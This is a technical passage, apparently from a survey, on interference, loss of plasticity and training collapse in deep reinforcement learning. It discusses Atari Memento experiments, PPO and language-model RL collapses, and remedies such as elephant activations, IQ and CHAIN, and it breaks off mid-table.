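The causes can also occur together. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) found a collapse in PPO that begins as a loss of plasticity and then produces interference. The paper tracked the *feature rank*, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. This rank fell in five of six Atari games and in most of the simulated robot tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and in three of four kinds of robot, and it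 collapsed sooner when PPO made more passes over each batch of data.

After such a collapse, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were inactive, so the policy gave the same almost uniform probabilities in every state. Copies of the network from around that time had also become much worse at fitting new targets, and the agents did not recover. Forgetting in the language model of Ding and colleagues was different, because that model regained its mathematics score after brief retraining. The policy can collapse without any deterioration in the critic, so poor value estimates need not be the cause.

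Interference becomes a problem when only a few units still respond. Suppose only one does, with an output of 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and the policy gives two actions equal probability in both states. PPO raises the probability of the first action at x from 0.5 to 0.6, the most that a 20% clipping limit allows. Because the policy relies on the same unit in both states, the same update raises that action's probability at y to 0.69, an increase of 38%. As the network deteriorates, clipping at one state therefore no longer limits the change at others. In a PPO agent, a rise in interference just before a collapse may thus be a symptom of lost plasticity.

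Optimiser effects arise because Adam, the most common optimiser, divides a short-term average of recent gradients by the square root of a longer-term average of their squares. If the gradients have been tiny for a long time and then become large, the short-term average catches up first. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a weight can then move by up to about 6.6 times the normal step. With equal decay rates, it never moves by more than the normal step. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) discusses two proposed remedies for such abrupt changes: making the decay rates equal and resetting the averages.

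Neither remedy is reliable, so Adam is probably not the whole explanation. When Moalla and colleagues tried both, the features improved in Atari games, but some agents still collapsed. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes a PPO agent that reached a score of about 800 and became unstable after 600,000 steps. With equal decay rates, the agent learned faster but also collapsed quickly.

The learning rate also affects collapse. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), an actor-critic agent collapsed after substantial learning in an environment whose rewards change abruptly. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ it collapsed much earlier, and at 10⁻⁹ it learned slowly but did not collapse within 500 epochs. Such results cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from that of interference, because larger steps increase both the size of the jumps and the damage to other states. *Moments Matter* (2026) reports that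 a slight change in a policy's weights can sometimes change its behaviour disproportionately, so performance can fall suddenly without a long build-up of errors.

### Collapse in language-model training

Recent reports from language-model training describe collapses with many causes. The most familiar cause is lost exploration, which researchers detect from the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the model's answers to a question become identical. In another pattern, training looks stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapses because the learning rate stayed at its peak while entropy fell.

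A model that has found good answers should become more certain, so low entropy alone is not a failure. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains models to carry out long research tasks, therefore counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it lasts and the reward has stopped improving. Training then resumes from the last model saved before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive for variety. The collapsed PPO agents of Moalla and colleagues instead had high entropy, because their actions had become nearly random.

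Other collapses start with the reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) studied models that earned a bonus for short correct answers. Every setting that also penalised long incorrect answers eventually collapsed. Reasoning became very short, and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak. One run without the penalty also collapsed, so the penalty was not the only cause.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) goes further by removing suspected causes one at a time. When a model trains on answers from an older version of itself, some *tokens* (the words or word pieces that make up an answer) may have become extremely unlikely under the current version. Such tokens gave early warning of a collapse, so a correlation alone would have implicated them, but excluding them from training did not prevent it. The collapse was prevented only when the text that followed those tokens was excluded. The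 harm came from training on text that followed an opening the current model would hardly ever produce.

Interference may contribute to at least one of these failures. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), small models learning to use software tools had sudden drops in reward. As training went on, fragments of the special markers that frame a tool call increasingly appeared in ordinary replies. The models were mainly confusing markers with separate uses, rather than losing their underlying ability. Extra supervised training on tool use made the collapses less common. Updates on one kind of output may have altered another, as in interference, but the analysis is based on the models' responses and does not measure the effects of individual updates.

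Some collapses do not recur under the same settings. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a run in which a small Gemma 4 model's accuracy fell to zero while its loss and gradients spiked. The collapse did not recur when the researchers repeated the run with the same random seeds for the model and the data.

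## The Atari evidence that interference holds back single-task agents

To show that interference causes an agent's failures, an experiment has to remove the interference and change as little else as possible. Fedus and colleagues tried this on Atari by training a separate network on the later part of a game.

### The Memento experiment

The researchers began with Montezuma's Revenge and a Rainbow agent that also received an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching states it had seldom visited. The agent's score stopped rising at 6,600, and none of five runs reliably got past that score. They then saved a position in which the agent had 6,600 points and trained a new agent, with the same architecture, that started every game from there. The two agents had separate weights, so training the new one on the later rooms could not damage what the original had learned about the earlier ones.

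The new agent reliably made further progress, and repeated restarts raised the highest score to 14,500. Fedus and colleagues call this the Memento observation, after a film about a man with amnesia who has to act without remembering how he got there. They also found it in Gravitar and Venture. In Private Eye the new agent scored slightly lower, because the game has a countdown timer and a late start leaves less time.

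To cover the whole Atari suite, they automated the choice of position by taking a game played by the trained agent and saving the state in which it first reached its highest score. This time the agents had no exploration bonus. With Rainbow, the Memento agent beat the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25.0%. With DQN, the median gain was 17%. The games that improved included Breakout and Asterix, which have no sequence of rooms to work through. Where the method failed, the saved position was usually bad, and sometimes the agent could not escape it.

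### More training, more capacity and other starting points

A Memento agent has extra training and a second set of weights, and either could explain its gain. The table compares it with Rainbow agents that had one of these advantages but still played from the beginning of the game, and with a Memento agent that started from several saved states.

| Change to Rainbow | Median gain across the Atari suite |
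|---|---|
| Memento agent, one starting state | 25.0% |
| Memento agent, several starting states | 11.9% |
| Twice the training (400 million frames) | 3.3% |
| Twice the network capacity | 7.4% |

The 7.4% median gain from added capacity is uncertain, because a caption in the paper's appendix states that there was no median gain. Even 7.4% is less than a third of the Memento gain. In Montezuma's Revenge, neither longer training nor a larger network got the agent reliably past 6,600 points, whether its targets used one, three or ten steps of actual rewards.

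Starting from several states cut the median gain by more than half, although a larger share of games improved. Fedus and colleagues attribute the lower median to the harder problem of generalising across starting points. Part of the original 25% gain may therefore reflect intensive practice on a single position. More games probably improved because the result no longer depended on one starting position, from which the agent might be unable to progress.

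In Montezuma's Revenge, a Memento agent that inherited the original agent's weights did as well as one that started from random weights. What the original network had learned in the early rooms gave the new agent no detectable help in the later ones.

### Training on one score at a time

In the Memento experiment, Fedus and colleagues inferred interference from a change in score. In a second experiment, they measured it more directly by comparing score contexts within a game. They took a Rainbow agent whose buffer held transitions from several contexts, trained it on transitions from just one, and measured how the TD errors changed in every context. Repeating this for each context gives a matrix of percentage changes. For example, if training on context 1 raises the average error in context 3 from 0.10 to 0.15, the entry in row 1 and column 3 is +50%.

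The target network stayed frozen during each measurement, which lasted up to 2,000 updates in this agent. Each stored transition therefore had a fixed label, so its error could rise only because the updates changed the network's estimate. The agent also collected no new data, so changes in its policy could not affect the result. The test therefore isolates the damage done through shared weights, but it cannot show how bootstrapping would later spread that damage to other states.

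In Pong, training on one score reduced the errors at nearly all the others. Qbert was similar, except that training on later contexts raised the errors at the opening score. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five contexts reduced the errors there and raised them in the other four. In Breakout, training on one context also mostly raised the errors in others, and training on late contexts damaged early ones more than the reverse. Damage to early contexts is more dangerous because the agent has to play through the early part of the game to reach the late part.

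Fedus and colleagues treat the agreement between the two experiments as a successful prediction. Pong and Qbert gained little from a Memento agent, so they should show little interference, and they did. But the comparison covers only four games, and Pong is a weak test. A match ends at 21 points and a trained agent wins nearly every point, so a Memento agent could hardly raise the score even if interference were severe.

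The score is also a rough marker of context. In Montezuma's Revenge, it tends to change at milestones such as picking up a key, but the agent can wander through several rooms without scoring or return to the same room with a different score. Putting near-identical screens into different contexts should make the contexts look more alike and so hide interference. In Breakout, splitting by score could instead create interference, because every brick changes the score. A context may then contain few transitions, and a network trained only on those can overfit them and get worse everywhere else.

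The procedure is harsher than ordinary training, because a normal batch usually mixes contexts. It is less artificial than it sounds, though, because the sampling record from Montezuma's Revenge shows that the agent spent long periods training almost entirely on one context.

### A late start makes the game easier

The hardest objection to answer is that the Memento agent never has to reach the position it starts from. If the original agent gets to the 6,600-point position in one game out of ten, the Memento agent has ten attempts at the next room for every one the original had. Doubling the original's training only doubles its attempts, so the 3.3% control does not come close to matching this advantage. The advantage also affects the comparison of speed. Fedus and colleagues report that the Memento agent needed 5 million frames to achieve the gain that longer training achieved in 200 million,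 but the Memento agent used none of its frames to reach its starting position.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, calculated how much it can help to start an agent closer to the reward. In their example, an agent follows a cliff path of N steps. At each step, one action moves it forward and the other makes it fall, and the only reward is at the end. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, or about a million for a path of 20. If the agent starts one step from the end and its starting point moves back each time it succeeds, the training time grows only with N².

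They applied this to Montezuma's Revenge, using a recorded game that scored 71,500. The agent began near the end of the recording, and its starting point moved back whenever at least 20% of its games matched the recorded score from that point on. Once the starting point reached the beginning of the game, a single network scored 74,500. So one network can learn much more of the game than it takes to reach the 6,600 plateau, without a second network playing any part of it.

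This doesn't rule out interference in the original Rainbow agent. Salimans and Chen used a much larger network than usual and trained it for about 50 billion frames. Their procedure also protects old skills. When the agent starts a little earlier, it still has to play through the later stages it has learned, so those stages stay in the training data. The resulting policy was fragile, and its average score dropped to 8,400 with a 1% chance of random actions.

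Other agents have scored much higher by handling exploration separately. Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (2020), returns to a promising state before it starts exploring, and it passed the human world record of 1.2 million points. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), a search procedure first finds high-scoring routes, and a network then learns to play from ten of them by the same backward method. Ten such networks averaged 196,312 points, with scores from 130,501 to 263,111. Training the networks took far more frames than finding the routes, so exploration is not the only obstacle in this game. However, learning could require that many frames for many reasons besides interference.

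The score of 6,600 is a reason to suspect an obstacle in the game. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), two earlier agents with different exploration bonuses also peaked at exactly 6,600, after visiting 14 and 15 rooms. Scores in Montezuma's Revenge come in large steps, so some coincidence is likely. Still, a difficult passage at that point would explain the shared maximum more simply than interference happening to stop three different agents in the same place.

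Fedus and colleagues reply that the original agent's buffer did contain transitions with scores above 6,600. They argue that the agent had got past the barrier but could not learn the values of the new region without damaging those of the old one, so the high-scoring transitions eventually dropped out of the buffer. The transitions show that the agent did find a way through, but it may not have done so often enough to learn from, even with no interference.

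A head start in points is a lesser worry, because the Memento agents' gain across the Atari suite was only about 3% after 5 million frames and kept growing, so most of it came from learning. An agent might still look better before it has learned anything, since the saved state comes from the highest point of a game that may have been lucky.

An earlier workshop version of the work, *MEMENTO*, describes one agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge from the start, with a separate value function for each score context. This agent learned better than the ordinary one. The researchers then trained a single network of the original size to reproduce what the separate functions had learned. That network could represent the solution, so lack of capacity cannot explain why ordinary training failed to find it. This experiment is better evidence for interference than the score of 14,500 because the agent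 plays the whole game. The separate functions add capacity during training, but doubling the capacity of a single network had not helped.

A cleaner test of the late start would train one network on games that begin half the time from the start and half the time from the saved position. If it learned both parts, the original agent's main problem was too little practice past the saved position. If its early play got worse as its late play improved, interference would be the better explanation.

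### Loss of plasticity as a rival explanation

Later research has mostly explained such plateaus in other ways. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) cites the Atari experiments as a sign that training a network on a sequence of similar problems can make it worse at learning the next one. On this view, the agent stalls because its network has lost plasticity, whether or not it has forgotten anything.

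Lyle and colleagues tested a remedy that adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to stay close to a fixed multiple of their initial values, which helps stop the hidden features from collapsing. It greatly improved Rainbow's score in Montezuma's Revenge. With the same change, Double DQN, which normally scores zero there, overtook ordinary Rainbow late in training, although it still explored only by taking occasional random actions. Poor exploration therefore can't fully explain failure in this game. Holding features in place may also limit interference, and they note that similar methods exist for preventing catastrophic forgetting.

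Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, designed a more specific test. Partway through training, they froze the last layers of the network and added two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set of layers. Only one copy went on learning. If f is the output of the old layers, g that of the copy that learns and g₀ that of the frozen copy, the network's output for a state s became

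$$f(s) + g(s) - g_0(s)$$

The two new terms cancel at first, so the switch does not immediately change the agent's behaviour. It also leaves the number of trainable weights the same. If the agent then learns more than an untouched copy, this is probably because its old layers had lost plasticity. Unlike a Memento agent, the agent still plays from the beginning of the game.

They applied this to Double DQN on 57 Atari games. By eye, they judged that 12 games improved consistently, 18 improved slightly, 24 hardly changed and 3 got worse. In Phoenix, where the original agent had stopped improving, the final score doubled. In Assault, the agent stayed stuck at about 2,800 points. Watching the game showed that enemies begin to appear from the sides at that score, and the agent has to start using two actions that had been useless until then. A plateau at a fixed score can therefore be an exploration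 problem, even in a simple shooting game.

The four games with TD-error matrices allow a rough comparison of the two explanations.

| Game | Effect of training on other score contexts | Memento agent | Fresh last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Mostly transfer | Little or no gain | Negligible |
| Qbert | Mostly transfer, harm to the opening | Little or no gain | Negligible |
| Breakout | Mostly harm | Gain | Consistent gain |
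| Montezuma's Revenge | Mostly harm | Gain | Negligible |

Both explanations fit the first three games equally well. In Montezuma's Revenge, a Double DQN agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn with its fresh layers, so the comparison is uninformative even though it seems to favour interference.

The copied weights are better evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, a Memento agent that inherited the original network's weights learned no more slowly than one with random weights. It should have learned more slowly if the original network had lost much of its plasticity, so loss of plasticity is an unlikely explanation of the original agent's plateau. This result does not apply to games such as Phoenix, where fresh layers alone were enough to restart learning.

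A fresh network can also help even when it handles the entire task. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers periodically reset part of an agent's network while it continued on the same task. On some simulated robot tasks, such as making a humanoid run, the agent went on to perform better than it had before the resets. A gain after a restart therefore does not by itself show that two parts of a task were interfering.

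Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Montezuma's Revenge with a PPO agent that had an exploration bonus. After every update, they shrank all the weights very slightly and added a little random noise, which keeps a network closer to its initial state. Over 20 runs, these agents earned more reward than unmodified ones. Juliani and Ash point out that each newly discovered room adds unfamiliar images to the agent's data, so loss of plasticity and interference between rooms could both arise there. They leave telling the two apart to future work.

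### Plateaus and collapses

The original agent in the Memento experiment had stopped improving, but its score had not fallen. The experiment therefore provides evidence about plateaus but little direct evidence about performance collapse.

Interference could produce a plateau in at least two ways. Learning about the later rooms might damage an agent's play in the earlier ones, so that it reaches the later rooms less often and has to relearn the early game. Fedus and colleagues propose roughly this account, in which a series of small collapses keeps the average score flat. Alternatively, the agent might never learn the later rooms because training on the earlier ones holds it back, as in the two-context bandit of Schaul and colleagues. A separate network should get further under either account, so the Memento score can't distinguish between them. Measuring the return of a single run often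 enough could, because repeated dips would favour the first account.

The TD-error matrices bear more directly on collapse, because they measure damage to estimates for parts of the game the agent had already learned. They do not show whether that damage changed which action ranked highest, or whether the agent then played worse from the start of the game. The correlation Liu and colleagues found involves drops below an agent's earlier best, but it comes from CartPole and Acrobot, which are far simpler than any Atari game.

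## Methods that reduce interference and what they show about its cause

The second premise of the argument is that updates on some states change the network's outputs for others. Methods that limit this effect test whether it matters. If these changes hurt performance, reducing them should raise the agent's return. The gain should be largest with a small replay buffer, because later updates then have less chance to undo the harmful changes.

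Most methods that reduce interference also change something else, such as the effective step size or the number of weights. The informative comparisons hold those other factors fixed.

### Local representations

The oldest approach gives each input its own small set of weights. Tile coding did this completely in the two-room gridworld, where a linear estimator used its output. In 2020, Ghiassian and colleagues used tile coding to preprocess the inputs to a neural network, so the network received a long vector of mostly zeros. Distant states then use different weights in the first layer but still share the weights in later layers.

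In 2019, Lo and Ghiassian used a self-organising map. The map stores prototype inputs and controls which hidden units respond, so each state mainly trains the units associated with nearby prototypes. Another method trains a sparse network by adding a penalty that keeps most hidden units near zero for any one input. The original version needed pretraining on a large batch of data from a fixed policy.

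Zhang and colleagues added each method to DQN and compared them on four small control tasks. The table gives the highest average return during training, over five runs with a buffer of only 100 transitions. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Task | DQN | Sparse penalty | Self-organising map | Tile-coded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (200 steps) | 185.4 | 182.9 | 200.0 | 174.1 |
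| CartPole (500 steps) | 421.5 | 445.6 | 490.0 | 341.1 |
| Pendulum | −375.2 | −567.1 | −834.7 | −438.0 |
| Acrobot | −89.2 | −89.4 | −218.2 | −426.5 |

Tile coding was worse than plain DQN on all four tasks. The self-organising map helped on both versions of CartPole and did badly on the other two tasks. The researchers ran these methods as baselines for their own, and they trained the sparse network without its pretraining, so the figures may understate how well each can perform. The results still show that the drawbacks of a more local representation can outweigh its benefits. An agent that learns each region separately needs more data and often a larger network, and tile coding becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions.

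Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, give another reason why sparse features can disappoint. For a network with one hidden layer, the kernel between states A and B is

$$k(A,B) = \sum_i h_i(A)\,h_i(B) \;+\; (A\cdot B + 1)\sum_i u_i^2\, g_i(A)\,g_i(B)$$

Here h_i is the output of hidden unit i, g_i is the slope of its activation function at that input, and u_i is the weight from the unit to the network's output. Sparse features make the first sum small because few units are active for both states. The second sum depends on slopes, which can be steep even when a unit's output is zero. For example, the common activation function tanh has its steepest slope at zero, where its output is also zero. Training on B can therefore still change the estimate for A.

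Their remedy is a bell-shaped activation function, named after the elephant that never forgets:

$$E(z) = \frac{1}{1 + |z/a|^d}$$

With a = 0.2 and d = 4, the values used on small tasks, the output is 1 at z = 0, 0.5 at z = 0.2 and 0.06 at z = 0.4. By z = 1 both the output and the slope are close to zero, so a unit contributes to the network's output and learns from the data only for a narrow range of inputs.

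The first test of the elephant network involved no reinforcement learning. Each network had to learn a sine curve from 200 points, presented once each from left to right. The elephant network's final error was about a hundredth of that of networks with ordinary activation functions or with the sparse penalty. The labels were fixed and correct, so only the order of the data could cause forgetting.

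The researchers then ran DQN on four small tasks with buffers from 32 to 10,000 transitions. As the buffer shrank, performance stayed high with elephant units but dropped sharply with the five alternatives, including three that other researchers had designed to produce sparse features. The researchers chose the best of eight learning rates, from 0.01 to 0.000003, for each combination of activation function and buffer size, so a difference in effective step size is unlikely to explain the result. Replacing a standard activation function also adds no weights, so the advantage does not come from a larger network. This is among the least confounded evidence available, but it comes only from small tasks.

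Elephant units also raised the combined scores of DQN and Rainbow on ten Atari games with a buffer of a million transitions. In Amidar, the gradients for different transitions stayed nearly orthogonal throughout training with elephant units, while some pairs clearly overlapped with the standard rectified linear units. But every activation function used the same default learning rate, and a buffer of that size should already prevent much of the forgetting, so some of the gain may come from easier optimisation.

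The best width also varied between games, with a ≈ 0.1 for Battlezone and a ≈ 1.2 for Qbert. The larger value lets each unit respond to a much wider range of inputs. Qbert is one of the games where Fedus and colleagues found mostly positive transfer between scores. Two games are far too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect narrow units to help less when an agent's updates already help one another.

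### One output head per context

Zhang and colleagues' interference-aware Q-learning (IQ) sorts states into contexts while the agent plays. Each context has its own output layer, or *head*, but all contexts share a representation.

The method sorts states into contexts with online k-means clustering. It keeps k centres, one per context, assigns each new state to the nearest centre and moves that centre slightly towards the state. It stores the context with the transition, so it does not need to sort that state again. For Atari, where distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity, it first passes each screen through a network with random, frozen weights that reduces it to 50 numbers. Zhang and colleagues used three contexts for the control tasks and four for Atari.

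Separate heads do not protect the shared layers, so the loss has a second part:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(y - Q(s,a,\omega(s))\big)\right] + \lambda \sum_{\omega_i \neq \omega(s)} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(Q^-(s,a,\omega_i) - Q(s,a,\omega_i)\big)\right]$$

Here ω(s) is the context of state s, y is the usual bootstrapped target, and ℓ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The first term trains the head for the current context. The second, a *distillation* term, keeps the other heads' outputs close to Q⁻, the outputs of an older copy of the network. Its weight λ is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of random actions, so protection increases as the agent explores less and has learned more that it could forget.

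The distillation term protects old knowledge only indirectly. When the batch contains square 5 of the corridor, the term holds the heads for other contexts at their old outputs for square 5, but the agent will later need those heads' outputs for squares 2 and 3. The term helps preserve those outputs only if keeping the heads steady on one set of states also keeps them steady on another.

The next table compares DQN with IQ on the control tasks at three buffer sizes. Each cell gives the two methods' highest returns during training, with DQN first.

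| Task | 1 transition | 100 transitions | 50,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (200 steps) | 106.0 / 200.0 | 185.4 / 200.0 | 200.0 / 200.0 |
| CartPole (500 steps) | 188.4 / 489.3 | 421.5 / 498.5 | 497.7 / 500.0 |
| Pendulum | −1165.3 / −1018.1 | −375.2 / −209.1 | −134.9 / −140.0 |
| Acrobot | −222.1 / −91.7 | −89.2 / −85.7 | −85.4 / −82.9 |

The advantage mostly shrinks as the buffer grows, as the account predicts. However, CartPole has a maximum score, so no method could show much of a gain with 50,000 transitions. The highest return also does not reflect any later collapse. The learning curves show that DQN, even with the largest buffer, learned both versions of CartPole quickly and then collapsed, while IQ was more stable.

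On Atari, the agents trained for ten million steps with either 10,000 or a million stored transitions. Each cell lists the original agent's score first and the score of the same agent with IQ second.

| Game | DQN, 10,000 | DQN, 1 million | Rainbow, 10,000 | Rainbow, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.2 / 16.7 | 15.0 / 16.3 | 17.1 / 17.7 | 19.1 / 19.0 |
| Breakout | 71.6 / 90.5 | 80.9 / 97.4 | 59.3 / 67.6 | 62.1 / 66.7 |
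| Carnival | 4,327 / 5,073 | 4,589 / 4,640 | 4,530 / 4,928 | 4,788 / 5,289 |
| Freeway | 0.5 / 0.5 | 19.5 / 25.8 | 25.7 / 32.3 | 33.2 / 33.3 |
| Tennis | −13.2 / −10.7 | −1.3 / −0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Fishing Derby | −23.8 / −23.5 | 9.7 / 7.5 | −2.7 / −2.4 | 29.4 / 30.8 |

The gains are much smaller than on the control tasks and do not vary consistently with buffer size. Breakout improved in all four settings, while Pong hardly changed. This matches the measurements of Fedus and colleagues, although Pong again leaves little room for improvement. They found that training at one score mostly did harm at other scores in Breakout and mostly helped in Pong. IQ also needs about a third more computation on Breakout.

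Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of IQ one at a time on the control tasks, with a buffer of 100. In the most useful test, they replaced the clusters with a random division of the state space. The agent kept the same number of heads and the same distillation term, so its capacity and regularisation were unchanged, but it did worse in most cases. This supports the idea that it matters which states share an output.

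Part of IQ's advantage over DQN, however, may come from slower learning. In another of these tests, an agent with a single head and the distillation penalty beat plain DQN, and on Pendulum it also beat full IQ. With one head, the penalty applies to the same estimate that the update changes. For small errors and λ near 1, the loss is then lowest halfway between the target and the old estimate, so the network moves about half as far as it would without the penalty before the old copy is refreshed.

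### Updates that look ahead

Liu and colleagues change the update itself. Their *online-aware* methods look for weights that will still have a low error after several further updates. The version that worked best borrows a procedure called Reptile. From the current weights θ, the program makes n trial updates on different random batches and arrives at θₙ. It then moves the real weights part of the way:

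$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\theta_n - \theta)$$

In the two-state example, the estimate for A starts at its correct value of 1, and the estimate for B starts at 0 but should be −1. A single batch containing both states, with step size 0.5, moves B to −0.5 and A to 0.75, because A starts with no error and so adds nothing to the update. A's error grows by half as much as B's shrinks. If the program instead makes a trial update on B and then one on A, each with step size 1, the second update corrects the error that the first caused in A, leaving A at 1 and B at −0.75. In the opposite order, A ends at 0.5 and B at −1. Averaged over both orders, A's error grows by only 0.29 for every 1 that B's shrinks.

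Experiments on CartPole and Acrobot, with 30 runs per agent, compared an online-aware agent with one that used batches 10 to 40 times larger and another with a term that directly rewards agreement between the gradients of two batches. Without target networks, the online-aware agent had much less interference, smaller drops in performance and higher returns. Neither alternative reduced interference nearly as well, and larger batches increased it in two cases. Gradient agreement captures only the first-order effect of an update, while the online-aware agent's trial updates also include the effect of curvature.

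The comparison controls for the amount of data and, through a search over step sizes, for the size of the updates, but not for the number of consecutive updates. With α = 1, a value the search included, the method is n ordinary updates in a row. Liu and colleagues did not report results for an agent that makes 5 to 20 ordinary updates per step, which would be the right comparison.

The method helped less when the agent used target networks, which already reduce interference. The benefit was clear on CartPole but slight on Acrobot, where a scaled-up baseline did better than the method. The method therefore helped more on the task where the ordinary agent with the same wide network had more interference and larger drops.

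### Penalising changes on a second batch

The *CHAIN* method of Tang and Berseth, from *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, penalises churn directly. At each update the program draws a second batch B_ref from the buffer and adds a term to the loss:

$$\lambda_Q\,\frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B_{\text{ref}}}\big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,a) - Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(s,a)\big)^2$$

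The penalty should measure how far the coming update will move these estimates, but the new weights do not exist yet, so the program compares the current weights with the previous ones. The penalty therefore pulls the estimates partly back to where they were one update ago, reversing helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Because the second batch comes from the same buffer as the first, the penalty does not directly protect states that have left the buffer. A version for policy networks penalises changes in the actions or their probabilities.

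In the MinAtar version of Breakout, CHAIN greatly reduced both value churn and the share of states in which the greedy action changed. It raised the scores of Double DQN across MinAtar, with the largest gains in Asterix and Seaquest. A penalty on change also slows learning, so Tang and Berseth tested whether slower learning alone would work as well. The table shows final returns without CHAIN, averaged over six runs. TD3 is an off-policy actor-critic method, and Walker2d and Ant are simulated robots.

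| Setting | Double DQN, Asterix | Double DQN, Freeway | TD3, Walker2d | TD3, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 15.05 | 49.21 | 4,059 | 3,069 |
| Half the learning rate | 19.26 | 55.83 | 2,775 | 2,409 |
| A tenth of the learning rate | 16.20 | 49.20 | 1,314 | 1,024 |
| Target network five times slower | 11.36 | 50.76 | 3,170 | 3,375 |
| Target network five times faster | 18.26 | 54.33 | 4,057 | 2,743 |

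They conclude that slowing learning does not solve the problem. That holds for TD3, which lost 22–32% of its return when they halved the learning rate. Penalising changes in TD3's policy often raised its return, most clearly on Ant, so slower learning is a poor explanation for that gain. In the same table, however, halving Double DQN's learning rate raised its score by 28% in Asterix and 13% in Freeway, so some of CHAIN's benefit there may reflect a default learning rate that was too high.

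The method also improved Implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset, on five of six maze tasks with either a value or a policy penalty. On one maze, the score rose from 54 to 72 with the value penalty. The baseline scores came from a public benchmark, and several of the differences are within the margin of error. If the gains are real, they show that churn can do harm even when the data never shift, as in the collapses that Ostrovski and colleagues found on frozen data. They support the claim that side effects on other states matter, but not the claim that shifting data make those effects harmful.

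Tang and Berseth argue that CHAIN also helps preserve plasticity, because it discourages the kernel from making all states respond alike. A higher return could then come from learning new things better rather than from retaining old knowledge.

### Protecting the directions of other inputs

Ma and colleagues constrain the update without adding a penalty. In each layer of the policy network, their method records the average direction of the inputs in recent batches and groups these directions into clusters, usually two. When it trains on a batch, it finds the nearest cluster centre and removes any part of the update that lies along the other centres, so the layer's outputs for inputs in those directions stay the same.

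In the two-state example, the ordinary update on B is a multiple of B's features, (0, 1, 1). Removing the part that lies along A's features, (1, 0, 1), leaves (−0.5, 1, 0.5). With a step size of 2/3, the weights become (1.33, −0.67, −0.33), which give 1 for A and −1 for B. This method still works when the error at A is zero because it uses A's features. A projection based on loss gradients does not, because the gradient at A is then zero too.

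The method protects the centre of a cluster of states but not each state around it. It also treats each layer separately, so a change in an early layer can still alter the inputs to a later one.

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on experience generated by that model. Adding these layers to its policy network raised its average score on 19 simulated control tasks with camera images from 752 to 823, or about 9%, after a million steps. On 18 tasks with direct measurements of the robot's state, the average rose by 12.6% after 250,000 steps. The biggest changes came on hard tasks, such as swinging up a two-part arm, where the score rose from 210 to 322. The layers also improved SAC and another agent, CURL, on three tasks after 500,000 steps.

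Each result comes from only three runs, and the experiments do not measure whether the agent forgot less. The projection also shortens each update by discarding part of it. In the example, the length of the update direction falls from 1.41 to 1.22. The gain could therefore come from smaller steps in the policy network. A control that removed an equally large part in a random direction would show whether it matters which part the program removes.

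### Overlap that the agent's own behaviour preserves

The most carefully controlled recent experiments concern features that share space in a network. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent chooses one of two branches, S or E, then sees two of three numbers and has to report both. Its internal representation has only two dimensions, so at least two of the three numbers must overlap.

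On branch S, numbers 1 and 2 never appear together, so the best representation for an agent that always chooses S lets them share a direction. On branch E they appear together half the time, and an agent with that representation confuses them. Suppose E gives a bonus of 0.5 before any penalty for errors. With the representation fitted to S, the agent receives 0 on S and −0.5 on E, so it stays with S and never sees the data that would show it that E is better. If it had chosen E and refitted its representation, it would have received 0.5.

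The researchers tested this with PPO agents that had the same number of weights but a representation with either 2 or 64 dimensions. With 2 dimensions, all 100 agents that initially preferred E ended up preferring E, but only 4 of the 100 that initially preferred S did. With 64 dimensions, every agent ended up preferring E. Because the networks had the same number of weights, their size can't explain the difference, and comparing agents with different starting preferences isolates the effect of the agent's own data. However, under the definitions used so far, this is partly a lack of capacity, since no setting of a two-dimensional representation can keep all three numbers apart. The agents also may not have lost a skill they once had.

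In a four-stage version of the task, researchers had some agents temporarily start their games from all four stages equally often. This improved the final return in all 20 pairs of runs with the small representation, and the gain lasted after normal starts resumed. A measure of interference fell to 0.039, compared with 0.259 under normal starts. But the return also improved in all 20 pairs when the researchers froze the layers that form the representation, so less overlap in those layers cannot be the whole explanation, and the varied starts also helped the rest of the agent.

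Shi and colleagues then continued training two existing agents, SAC and the model-based TD-MPC2, on standard robot tasks, with either a penalty on overlap or replay balanced across phases of the task. The table lists the returns after equal amounts of training.

| Change | TD-MPC2, finger | TD-MPC2, hopper | SAC, finger | SAC, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 749 | 177 | 258 | 40 |
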